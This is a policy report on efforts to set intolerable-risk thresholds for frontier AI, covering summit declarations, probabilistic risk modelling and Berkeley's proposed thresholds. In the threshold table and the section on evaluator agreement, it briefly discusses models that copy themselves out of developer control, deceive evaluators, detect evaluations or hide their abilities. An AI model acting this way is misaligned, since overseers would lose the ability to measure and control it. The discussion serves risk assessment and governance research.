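The organisers did report "an emerging consensus", but only about which dangers developers' frameworks cover. Developers often set capability thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously. This list is longer than the ministers', and the companies arrived at it without an intergovernmental definition. Some participants warned against groupthink, and against applying one standard to every danger when cybercrime is better documented than autonomous AI.

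Participants also acknowledged that setting thresholds means deciding "how safe is safe enough?", which depends on value judgements that a precise-looking probability can hide. They wanted governments, developers, civil society, academics and the public to stay involved in those judgements. The organisers listed open questions, including how to measure each type of threshold, how to build consensus and what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. They wrote that the Paris discussions had "started this urgent process", although ministers had hoped nine months earlier to have proposals ready by then.

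### The Paris and New Delhi declarations

The leaders' statement from the AI Action Summit (2025) contains no threshold and does not mention the promise to identify one. The signatories commended the summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety and wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity". Their main priorities were access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation, work, sustainability and international coordination.

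Fifty-eight countries signed, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. They included 21 of the 27 countries behind the Seoul ministerial statement, so most of the governments that had promised to work on thresholds endorsed a text that left thresholds out. China signed this time, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The British government complained that the text did not go far enough on global governance and national security.

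A year later, the New Delhi declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) did not refer to severe risks, thresholds or the Seoul statement. In its passage on secure and trusted AI, governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policies that enable innovation. They also welcomed a voluntary, non-binding platform for sharing tools, benchmarks and best practices. The published list of endorsers has 87 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* described another result of the summit, a voluntary commitment to evaluate AI systems across languages and cultures. Such tests can show whether a model works well in Hindi or Swahili, and perhaps whether its safeguards do, but they don't determine how much risk is acceptable.

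Neither summit therefore adopted a shared threshold, whether for severe or for intolerable risk.

### Who might take up the task now

The institutes have continued the technical part of the work. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that the institutes' network had met again in Seoul to develop best practice in evaluation. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that describes a body working on how to measure risk.

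Governments could also set thresholds through the United Nations. In Paris, they reaffirmed their commitment, made in the UN's Global Digital Compact, to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel. They asked for existing efforts to be aligned but did not assign the unfinished work on thresholds to either body. The AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could also cover thresholds, and it would include China, the only home government of an original signatory that did not join the ministerial statement. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, but the New Delhi declaration does not assign that summit any work on thresholds. As of October 2026, none of these processes appears to have taken up the ministers' promise, although outside campaigns such as the Global Call for AI Red Lines have pressed governments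 for an agreement.

### Reasons for the outcome

The governments do not appear to have explained why the proposals never came. The most common reason given in the sources is the state of the science. The ministers wrote in Seoul that they needed more empirical data on some risks, and the participants in Paris described how hard those risks are to estimate. This may explain why governments did not agree on a probability of harm, but it hardly explains why they did not agree on a list of capabilities, which the ministers had also planned to draw up. Developers had already published capability thresholds for biological weapons, and governments could have adopted a common version and revised it as the tests improved.

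The summits' priorities also changed. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) contrasted the earlier meetings' emphasis on frontier risks and safety guardrails with India's focus on development and practical uses. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

Two further explanations are inferences from the documents. The first is that nobody was responsible for finishing the work. The ministers named no lead government and no body to draft the proposals, and each new summit host set its own agenda. AISI and the OECD continued to work on the subject, but neither could commit other governments to a threshold.

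The second explanation is that governments gave up precision to gain signatures. The New Delhi text required very little, and the United States, Britain and China all supported it. Neither the Seoul ministerial statement nor the Paris statement had the support of all three. But the Paris statement was almost as undemanding, and the United States and Britain still refused to sign it.

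## Stating intolerable AI risk as a probability of harm

In June 2024, a few weeks after the Seoul summit, Koessler and colleagues described a way to set the level of intolerable risk that the commitments leave undefined. A regulator or company would first set the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm, then work back from that limit to the capabilities developers should test for. They urged companies to start experimenting with this method at once, although they thought risk estimates were too unreliable to be the sole basis for a release decision.

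### From a limit on harm to a test of the model

A developer can test whether a model has a capability, but the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. Training compute is an even weaker guide to harm. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination.

Most industries that have risk thresholds apply them directly, by comparing an estimate of the risk with the limit and adding safeguards until it is low enough. An AI developer could do this before a large training run or a release. Koessler and colleagues put more weight on an indirect method, which resembles how US nuclear regulators decide what safety measures to require. It has three steps:

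1. Someone sets a risk threshold.
2. The developer builds a risk model, which maps the steps that lead from a capability to harm. Nobody can map every path for a general-purpose technology, so the developer starts with a few important scenarios.
3. The developer works out which capabilities would push the risk above the threshold, and which safeguards would bring it back down. Those capabilities become the capability thresholds, and crossing one triggers the safeguards.

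This would resolve the conflict between paragraphs II and IV of the Seoul commitments, because the company would compare the residual risk with the risk threshold rather than the capability threshold.

Koessler and colleagues found that in 2024 companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that harm was. They warned that neglecting likelihood can make a capability threshold too strict, for example when the people who would misuse the model have no access to it.

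### What a risk threshold has to specify

A limit of "one in 10,000" means little until its author specifies, among other things, the harm it covers. The limit could apply to deaths, injuries or financial losses, or to an event that could lead to them, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. The probability of such an event is usually easier to estimate than the number of deaths, but an acceptable limit is harder to set because the harm that would follow is unknown.

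The range of scenarios that a limit covers also matters. US regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. Similarly, an AI developer that sets separate limits for biological, chemical and cyber attacks has accepted a total risk of roughly the sum of the three.

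Aviation regulators count risk per flight hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would fit the business cycle, but they note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop. A one-year threshold could therefore miss an attack that a model had made possible. A threshold can also be limited to a geographic area. US nuclear regulators consider people within one mile of a power station for individual risk and within 50 miles for risk to society. AI companies sell their services worldwide, so a threshold for AI may need no such limit.

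Whoever writes the threshold also has to decide which harms count as the model's effects. The legal test of whether the harm would have happened without the model would include a huge number of cases where the model contributed very little. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold could cover only direct effects. It would then include the victims of a criminal who used the model, but not workers who lost their jobs to AI.

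Many of these dangers existed before AI. For them, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the absolute amount of risk that AI adds. They note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The amount added depends on the baseline, which could be a world without AI or a world that already has competitors' models. If a company may also count the models it expects competitors to release, each company could behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

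Someone can choose the number only after that. Koessler and colleagues found three methods in other industries: looking at the risks people accept in daily life, as British regulators did; copying another industry; and weighing costs against benefits. Most regulators appear to have copied another industry, but this has not produced agreement about large accidents. One survey they cite found that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

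Maritime regulators have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis, which is rare. They took the ratio of benefits to deaths in aviation, using company revenue to measure the benefits, and applied it to shipping. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need a similar analysis because its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry, but revenue would leave out much of the value of scientific advances. Weighing benefits seems to contradict the idea that nobody may run an intolerable risk, whatever the benefit. Koessler and colleagues answer that benefits should count when someone sets the limit, but not when a company applies it.

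Some regulators are also especially averse to large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident with ten deaths and 1 in 10 million a year for one with 100 deaths, so the limit is 100 times stricter for ten times as many deaths.

### A worked example

Every figure in this example is invented except the limit. Suppose that terrorists around the world make two attempts a year at an attack that would kill 50 or more people. Without AI, each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success. A new model without safeguards would raise this to 0.05%. The added risk per year is the number of attempts multiplied by the increase in the chance of success:

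2 × (0.0005 − 0.0001) = 0.0008

This is 8 in 10,000. For the limit, the example borrows the British figure of 1 in 5,000 a year for an industrial accident that kills 50 or more, which equals 2 in 10,000. Nobody designed that figure for AI. The added risk is four times the limit, so the developer may release the model only if its safeguards remove at least three quarters of the added risk:

1 − 2/8 = 75%

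The answer changes a great deal if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten.

| Added risk per year without safeguards | Multiple of the limit | Share that safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 in 10,000 | 0.4 | None |
| 8 in 10,000 | 4 | 75% |
| 80 in 10,000 | 40 | 97.5% |

The number of attempts could account for the whole difference. One attempt every five years would give the top row, and 20 attempts a year would give the bottom row. The model and its test results would be the same in all three cases.

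A developer could derive a capability threshold from the same figures. With two attempts a year, the limit allows the chance of success to rise from 0.01% to 0.02%. No experiment could measure such a low rate directly, but the developer could divide an attack into stages. If there are four stages and an attacker without AI has a 10% chance of success at each, the overall chance is 0.01%. A model that raised the chance at every stage to 15% would raise the overall chance to about 0.05%. The overall chance reaches the 0.02% limit when the chance at each stage is just under 12%.

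The capability threshold would therefore be a rise from 10% to about 12% at each stage. Researchers would need thousands of participants with the model and thousands without it to reliably detect such a small difference. With a smaller study, they could easily fail to distinguish a model at the limit from one that adds four times as much risk.

The choice of baseline can be just as important. In this example, the risk without AI is already 2 in 10,000, the same as the limit. If the limit applied to total risk, no developer could release a model that helped attackers at all. If it applied to the risk that each model adds, five developers could each add 2 in 10,000, and together they might add 10 in 10,000. The total would be lower if the same attackers were choosing between models. Once one company had released a dangerous model, a competitor with an equally capable one could claim to add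 almost nothing. A limit for the whole industry would avoid these problems, but someone would have to divide it among the companies.

### Arguments for and against risk thresholds

For Koessler and colleagues, the main advantage of a risk threshold is that it directly concerns harm, whereas a capability threshold can be set for a capability that turns out to be harmless. Risk thresholds also allow comparisons between dangers. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons may unknowingly tolerate far more expected harm from one than from the other. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk estimates would reveal this difference without any threshold.

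A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. This is harder to do if the company has already committed to a risk threshold. The threshold does not dictate how to meet it, so the company can adopt better or cheaper safeguards as they appear.

But a company that can't change the limit has more reason to lower its risk estimate. In the worked example, it could assume two attempts every five years instead of two every year. The added risk would fall to 1.6 in 10,000, and the model would need no safeguards. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates or require companies to use a diverse group of outside assessors. Different assessors could also assess different stages of an attack, making it harder for any one of them to skew the total.

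Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for a developer to foresee, and that the developer is not responsible for many of the consequences. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts face the same problem and deal with it by limiting which consequences count. They think risk thresholds are most justified where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no company between the developer and the user could be held to account.

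The most serious objection is that nobody can estimate the risks well. There have been few incidents to learn from, and experts struggle with rare events and with dangers they have not thought of. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might attempt an attack.

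For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions, not determine them. An estimate above the threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, which could be able to veto the release. It might instead oblige the company to run more tests, some by outside evaluators. A company setting capability thresholds would consider the risk estimate alongside expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as backups for critical safeguards.

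This is sensible given the limited quality of the estimates, but it weakens the limit. A company could keep a capability threshold that is too lax by its own estimates, because it has good reasons to distrust them or because the capability is very beneficial. In the second case, the company could use the benefits to justify a risk it had called unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues would give risk thresholds a larger role as estimates improve.

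### Estimates of the risk from cyberattacks

The most detailed attempt to produce such estimates comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They want to be able to say with 90% confidence, for instance, that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion if a model scores above a certain level on a test.

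A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers first estimated the annual damage with little or no use of AI, then estimated how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks. A computer simulation drew repeatedly from the range of estimates to produce a distribution of annual losses in dollars.

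The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts assessed only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert (five benchmark tasks for each of ten factors), all with a range and a written rationale. The experts answered once, discussed their disagreements in an online workshop, and answered again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different cybersecurity experts. A human expert then looked for implausible answers.

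With the best AI available at the time, the estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large businesses. They fell partly because the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would sometimes mislead attackers or slow them down. The method also contributed to the fall, because the experts gave narrower ranges than those used for the baseline, which lowered the averages.

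The ransomware scenario shows how uncertain the results are. The human and simulated experts' estimates of the chance that each step of an attack would succeed differed by only 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, however, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. Combined, these differences meant that the human experts' predicted increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. In the worked example, an error of that size determines whether a developer needs to remove three quarters of the added risk or none of it.

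The nine humans also disagreed with one another, and their estimates of quantities diverged more as the benchmark tasks became harder. The estimates are therefore least certain for more capable future models, the models that thresholds mainly exist to control. The humans' average for total risk was higher than three quarters of the simulated outcomes because a few very large losses pulled it up.

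The models also leave out information a developer would need. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, and they do not include new defences that potential victims might adopt. They cannot yet estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. They produce an expected annual loss, which can hide a small chance of catastrophe. Murray and colleagues recognise that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, though they think the results can help people compare risks and set priorities.

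Splitting an attack into steps may not be the most accurate way to estimate its risk. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guessed that researchers would get better estimates by asking cybersecurity experts directly for the annual risk, and thought this especially likely when the experts know more about an AI model than its benchmark scores. But two experts who give different totals will not necessarily know why they differ. With step-by-step estimates, they can see that they disagree only about, say, the number of attackers.

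### Estimates of the risk from biological attacks

Biological attacks are much rarer, so researchers have less data on them. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases, expert opinion and the frequency of comparable events. It starts from a hypothetical test result in which AI increases by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. It then estimates how much this would raise the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. It gives low, middle and high estimates (the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles) and sets the reviewers' figures beside the author's so readers can see the disagreement.

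In *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, Kim and Potluri (2025) propose a score meant to resemble the expected number of casualties per incident. They divide an attack by a non-state group into research, procurement, building and deployment. A score per incident would not be enough for a yearly risk threshold, which also requires an estimate of how often people attempt such attacks.

History provides a weak check on such estimates. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk, but the bound is very loose. If the rate of attacks were constant, 20 years without one would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an average of one attack every seven years. Confirming a rate below 1 in 5,000 a year at the same confidence level would take about 15,000 years without an attack.

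### Problems that remain in 2026

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, published in 2026 after a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on the best way to model these risks. Researchers can model only some of the ways in which an AI system could cause harm, so many of their estimates may in effect be lower bounds. A lower bound above the limit shows that the developer needs safeguards, but the true risk may still be too high when the lower bound is below the limit. To show that a model is safe enough, the developer would need an upper bound, which is much harder to produce.

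Most risk models also assume that their uncertain quantities are independent, although an AI system that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others. In the worked example, suppose the developer thinks its model is equally likely to raise the chance of success at each stage to 20% or leave it at 10%. If its effects on the four stages are independent, the added risk is about 8 in 10,000 a year, as before. If the model helps either at every stage or at none, the added risk is about 15 in 10,000.

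Modelling these connections requires more data. A model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be connected, and one with ten has 45. The workshop paper describes a method proposed by Jackson and colleagues (2026) that represents such connections, along with defences, to estimate whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a threshold. The information this method requires can grow exponentially with the number of variables. In its standard form, the method also cannot represent attackers and defenders repeatedly adapting to each other.

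Nobody can yet check the results against catastrophes, because the catastrophes have not happened. The baseline is also becoming harder to establish, because attackers increasingly use AI in ways that outsiders can't see. Simulated experts are cheap, but using them means relying on AI models to judge the danger of similar AI models.

Researchers can partly check a risk model by running trials of single steps, such as how much an AI model helps a novice hacker, and comparing the results with the risk model's assumptions. They can also build several risk models with different assumptions. These might produce different estimates of the annual damage but the same result for which safeguard would reduce it most. That would help a company choose between safeguards, but not determine whether the remaining risk is intolerable.

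### The dispute over false precision

A figure such as 8 in 10,000 looks like a measurement even when it is the product of several guesses. Participants in the workshop doubted that the available data justified very detailed risk models, which may give "a false sense of accuracy". Koessler and colleagues also worry that a company could exploit the uncertainty to get the result it wants "with an added veneer of plausibility".

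The best reply is that capability thresholds depend on the same judgement but leave it unstated. Suppose the developer in the worked example never estimates a probability. It finds that its model has a dangerous capability, adds safeguards that remove 90% of the added risk, decides that this is enough, and releases the model. It has then accepted the residual risk without knowing whether that risk is above or below the borrowed limit. With two attempts a year, the residual risk is 0.8 in 10,000, well below the limit. With 20, it is 8 in 10,000, four times the limit.

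Numerical estimates are also easier to criticise. As Murray and colleagues point out, a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase the damage from cyberattacks is hard to refute. A prediction of a tenfold increase is clearly wrong if the yearly figures barely change.

This reply shows that a company has to make the judgement even if it avoids numbers, but a bad number could still lead to worse decisions than no number. If a company's estimate of a risk is ten times too low, it could drop a safeguard that it would otherwise have kept out of caution.

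Publishing a range reduces this danger. If the developer in the example can only estimate the added risk at between 0.8 and 80 in 10,000, it can still plan for the upper end and require safeguards that remove 97.5% of that risk. Someone has to decide beforehand how cautious to be, and Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety when the harm would be severe and irreversible.

The objection also applies more to estimating the risk than to setting a limit on it. A society can decide what probability of an AI-assisted attack it will tolerate even if scientists cannot estimate the actual probability.

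## Thresholds and red lines proposed by academics and civil society

Governments adopted no shared threshold at the Paris summit in February 2025, but researchers and campaigners had already begun to publish proposals. Some described thresholds that developers could test for, while others wanted governments to ban certain AI behaviours or uses.

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, produced the most detailed set of thresholds. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) started from the Seoul commitments' undefined notion of intolerable risk and proposed thresholds for eight kinds of risk. They published a first draft in November 2024, after a roundtable in Berkeley, and revised it after an online workshop that December. People from companies, governments, universities and civil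 society attended these meetings but did not necessarily endorse the recommendations.

### The Berkeley definition of intolerable risk

Raman and colleagues define intolerable AI risks as risks of severe harm to public safety or human rights, severe inequality or economic loss, or "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". The harm may come from deliberate misuse, a system failure, an unintended chain of events, or several failures that occur together or trigger one another.

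This is much more specific than the Seoul text about the kinds of harm that count, but it does not set a threshold for how much harm is too much. It leaves "severe" undefined, and people can disagree about what is "unwelcome". If millions of people came to prefer AI companions to human friends, many of their parents would call the change unwelcome, but many of the users would not.

Raman and colleagues accept that such judgements are subjective. They gave up trying to reconcile the existing lists of AI risks because they came to think that the differences reflected real differences between societies. A country's history of discrimination affects how much resentment a biased system will cause there, and damage to infrastructure that a rich country could recover from might be catastrophic in a poor one. They therefore want each policy framework to define intolerable risk from its own social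 and cultural perspective. This is hard to apply to a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer makes a single decision for every country.

In their view, no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, but regulators should give guidance on weighing benefits against substantial risks below that level. This matches the top band of the British scheme, except that HSE allowed for "exceptional reasons".

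### Why the scope grew from misuse to eight categories

The November draft covered only malicious use and defined its categories by what a model could do. The final version covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, model autonomy, persuasion and manipulation, deception, toxic content, discrimination, and socioeconomic disruption. Raman and colleagues left out environmental damage but did not dismiss it.

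They attribute the change to their workshops and to recent policy, especially the second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They had come to believe that the most likely harms would build up gradually, as companies and public bodies adopted AI in important areas of life. A hiring model that slightly disadvantages one group does little damage in one office, but if thousands of employers use it, it could shut many members of that group out of work without any single event that would alert a regulator. Raman and colleagues also argue that focusing only on advanced and sometimes futuristic capabilities would distract from present hazards and let the industry avoid responsibility for them.

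Developers generally prefer a narrower scope. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers founded, notes that many companies already have policies for a broad range of risks. It describes frontier safety frameworks as extra scrutiny for the most severe, large-scale risks, which conventional risk management may not handle adequately.

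Developers have an interest in keeping the list short, but there is also a good argument for doing so. A bank that uses a biased model to score loan applications can compare outcomes between groups, correct the model and compensate the applicants it wrongly refused. Nobody can put a pandemic right afterwards in this way, so it is more important to fix a limit for pandemics in advance. A framework that calls both biased lending and pandemics "intolerable" might make the word sound like a general term of disapproval.

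The Berkeley paper partly supports this objection. Raman and colleagues write that misinformation, unlike a dangerous weapons capability, may not call for a halt to development or deployment. It might instead call for keeping the model out of certain uses or requiring better safeguards. Under the Seoul commitments, however, a company promises not to deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold. If "intolerable" can also mean "unsuitable for hospitals", a company whose model crosses the threshold for biological weapons could claim that restrictions on use are enough.

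But a company that leaves a danger out of its framework has made no promise about it. It is better to keep the long list and state beside each threshold what happens when a model crosses it. Raman and colleagues do this only in part.

Their discussion of misinformation also shows how a society's tolerance can drift. They report that many experts consider the persuasive effects of current models already unacceptable, and ask whether it is too late to set a threshold. They suggest the answer might have been "a resounding yes" less than ten years ago, but people have since become used to social media. HSE based its limits partly on the risks that people already accepted. If regulators did the same for misinformation, the limit would loosen as the problem grew.

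### Principles for setting a threshold

Raman and colleagues want "good, not perfect" thresholds. They consider data on catastrophic AI risks scarce, and would rather set a cautious limit now and revise it later than wait for more data.

Raman and colleagues suggest leaving a margin of safety by placing the threshold where the increase in danger is "substantial", before it becomes "severe". The margin allows for capabilities that developers may miss and improvements that people may later make to a model whose weights are public. If the feared outcome is a novice performing like an expert, the threshold could be halfway between novice and expert performance.

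For some thresholds, Raman and colleagues recommend ignoring a developer's safeguards, because the safeguards that existed when they wrote were weak. Users can often get around a model's refusals, and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Ignoring safeguards would resolve the conflict between paragraphs II and IV of the Seoul commitments in the strictest way, but a company would gain nothing under such a threshold by building better filters.

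They also want developers to compare a model with an appropriate base case, such as what a person could achieve with a search engine and textbooks. Comparing it with other AI models would be misleading. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a dangerous task using the internet. A company publishes a model that raises this to 20%, and four more models follow, each adding ten percentage points. Each model adds little to the one before it, but with the fifth, 60% of novices succeed. A threshold of 25 points above the internet baseline would have blocked the third model's release. Using such a baseline is especially important for models with public weights, because nobody can withdraw them after a mistake is discovered.

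Raman and colleagues also propose that only substantial increases in danger should count as intolerable. Smaller detectable increases would prompt closer testing and more investment in safeguards. A large enough experiment can detect a tiny effect, so if every detectable effect counted against a company, the company would have a reason to run small, insensitive tests.

They would also consider how quickly society can defend itself. Companies can often fix a software flaw with an update, while physical defences against a biological weapon are slower and more expensive to build. It may therefore be right to draw a firm line earlier for CBRN weapons than for cyberattacks.

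### The proposed thresholds

The table shortens the thresholds that Raman and colleagues recommend. They intend each to cover only some of the dangers in its category.

| Category | A risk is intolerable if |
|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | The model is substantially more useful than baseline sources for information, planning and execution |
| Cyberattacks | The model can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, changes attackers' methods faster than defences develop, or exposes new kinds of target |
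| Model autonomy | The model can replicate itself, copy itself out of its developer's control, carry out critical steps in improving AI models, substantially accelerate sensitive research, or help develop offensive autonomous weapons |
| Persuasion and manipulation | AI-assisted fraud outpaces existing techniques, or misinformation causes immediate severe harm that its spread could worsen |
| Deception | The model can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its capabilities or safety |
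| Toxic content | The model complies with requests for illegal content, or its output has a strong link to large-scale violence or human rights violations |
| Discrimination | Bias exceeds acceptable industry standards and produces a substantial disparity in outcomes |
| Socioeconomic disruption | The system can displace many jobs without adequate mitigation, leaving large groups with no means to subsist |

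Several of these thresholds would be hard to apply. The toxic content threshold sets no minimum number of failures, so on a literal reading a model crosses it as soon as one user tricks it into producing something illegal. The discrimination threshold relies on "acceptable industry standards", which leaves part of the decision to the industry, although Raman and colleagues argue that companies cannot set the level alone. The socioeconomic disruption threshold depends on whether governments provide support such as a basic income, so the same model could be tolerable in one country and intolerable in another, and its developer could not tell which by testing it.

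Raman and colleagues expect others to make the thresholds more precise by adding a stated tolerance for risk and an estimate of likelihood. They illustrate this with misinformation that has "an increased reach rate of x%" and engagement above "the y% threshold". Another example combines a y% acceleration of AI research with a z% increase in the likelihood of losing control of a model. A regulator might use these quantities but would still have to choose the values. Raman and colleagues say that they "do not explicitly draw red lines for intolerable outcomes" and offer a template instead.

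Four months after their Berkeley paper, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) took a firmer position in an opinion article, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*. They argued that models were nearing the thresholds companies had set and that response plans "need to include saying no". The Berkeley paper notes that not every threshold warrants an immediate halt.

### The rule for CBRN weapons

The case study on CBRN weapons comes closest to a usable limit. Raman and colleagues did not base the limit on the probability of an attack, because such estimates are contested. They cite a study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated that accidental laboratory releases could cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. Critics disputed the study's many assumptions.

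Researchers rely instead on human uplift studies. They give one group of participants access to the internet and another group access to both the internet and an AI model, then ask both to plan an attack or complete part of one. Nobody carries out an attack, and experts compare the two groups' results.

Under the Berkeley rule, a model presents an intolerable risk if it does any of the following at any relevant stage of a CBRN attack:

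- It raises the attacker's estimated chance of success by at least 25 percentage points, assuming that the attacker tries.
- It raises the accuracy, completeness or another key dimension of the attack plan by at least 25 points on a scale of 0 to 100.
- Where evaluators use some other measure that compares people with experts, it takes a non-expert at least halfway to expert level, provided that this is a rise of at least 10 points.

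A model that raises the chance of success from 10% to 35% crosses the threshold, but one that raises it from 10% to 30% does not, even though it triples the chance.

Raman and colleagues chose the figure of 25 points to match approximately what Anthropic called a "yellow line", a warning level below its "red line" for models that bring a non-expert up to expert level. They considered the red line too permissive, so they set their threshold for intolerable risk at the warning level. Their preference for a wider safety margin is clear, but they do not explain why the warning level should be 25 points rather than 15 or 40.

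The rule is also less cautious than it looks. Take again the four-stage attack in which an attacker without AI has a 10% chance of success at each stage, or 0.01% overall. A model raises the chance at every stage to 34%, which is 24 points higher and just under the limit. The overall chance becomes:

0.34 × 0.34 × 0.34 × 0.34 ≈ 1.3%

The model has made a successful attack more than 130 times as likely, but the overall chance has risen by only 1.3 percentage points, so the model passes on that measure too. With two attempts a year, as before, the added risk is about 2.7% a year, more than 130 times the borrowed British limit of 1 in 5,000. These inputs are invented, but any rule based on a large increase at one stage can miss smaller increases that multiply across stages. Raman and colleagues advise evaluators to consider how capabilities interact, but the 25-point rule doesn't combine the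 stages.

The rule could be too strict in other cases, because it ignores whether a novice with a better plan could obtain the materials. Raman and colleagues write that a novice's access to such knowledge may appear tolerable if the chance of deploying a weapon is close to zero, but they prefer a conservative threshold as long as nobody can estimate that chance reliably.

### Whether two evaluators would agree

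Raman and colleagues call for thresholds on which several evaluators would agree, as the British government's 2023 guidance did. Their CBRN rule comes closest, but evaluators could still disagree for several reasons.

Suppose that novices score 40 out of 100 for the accuracy of their plans with the internet alone and 60 with the model, while experts score 80. One evaluator applies the rule for accuracy and finds a rise of 20 points, which is below the limit. Another reports the same results as progress towards expert level and finds the model over the threshold, because the novices have gone exactly halfway and the rise exceeds 10 points. Raman and colleagues reserve the halfway rule for results that evaluators express "in other terms", but they do not say who chooses the terms.

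Chance also affects the measured difference. If a study has 50 people in each group, and 10% succeed without the model and 30% with it, the difference is 20 percentage points, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 35. An evaluator who compares the measured difference with the threshold would pass the model, while one who compares the upper end of the interval would not. Raman and colleagues mention both methods and recommend a larger study when the interval includes the threshold. This is sensible, but a company under pressure to release a model may not want to wait for another study, and they do not say whether it must.

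One evaluator might test the model as customers receive it, while another removes its refusals, trains it on specialist data and gives it additional tools. Raman and colleagues recommend the second, more demanding kind of test. They also observe that baselines for novices and experts differ widely, so whether a model passes could depend on which group is used.

If evaluators agreed in advance on the participants, scale, statistical test and model version, they would probably reach the same verdict on most models, except those close to the limit.

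Agreement would be much harder on deception. Under the main threshold, a model must not be able to deceive its evaluators "substantially and persistently". Raman and colleagues express high confidence in this threshold but acknowledge that it is too general for developers to apply directly. They offer a preliminary test based on whether a model can recognise its situation. Without strong evidence that the model is aligned with human intentions, they would call the risk intolerable if the model can tell an evaluation from real use at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

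Two evaluators could easily apply the 60% figure, but the result would depend on how many questions they asked. A model that guesses has about a 25% chance of scoring 60% or more on 20 questions, and about a 3% chance on 100. Raman and colleagues point out that a model could also hide its abilities by answering at random. They advise regulators to rely mainly on the general wording, which evaluators would find harder to agree on, and to treat the 60% test as an illustration.

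For discrimination, Raman and colleagues cite a common rule of thumb that treats a ratio of outcomes between 0.8 and 1.2 as showing little disparity. Evaluators could calculate this ratio but might disagree about which groups to compare, since a model can treat women and ethnic minorities acceptably on average and still disadvantage women from one minority. Thresholds such as "highly sophisticated attacks" or a "substantial number of jobs" include no figure for evaluators to use. Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts between August and October 2024. The experts generally agreed that several groups should set thresholds together and that different types of threshold serve different purposes, but it remained unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

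### Prohibitions proposed by scientists

Unlike the thresholds in the Seoul commitments, a red line has no exception for adequate mitigation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which three of the Berkeley researchers co-wrote, traces the idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. These treat some risks as so unacceptable that governments should prohibit them rather than try to manage them.

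AI capabilities are harder to prohibit than landmines. Inspectors can count landmines and watch a government destroy them, but the same AI model can help one person with chemistry homework and another make a nerve agent. A red line for AI therefore has to describe what a model does or what people do with it.

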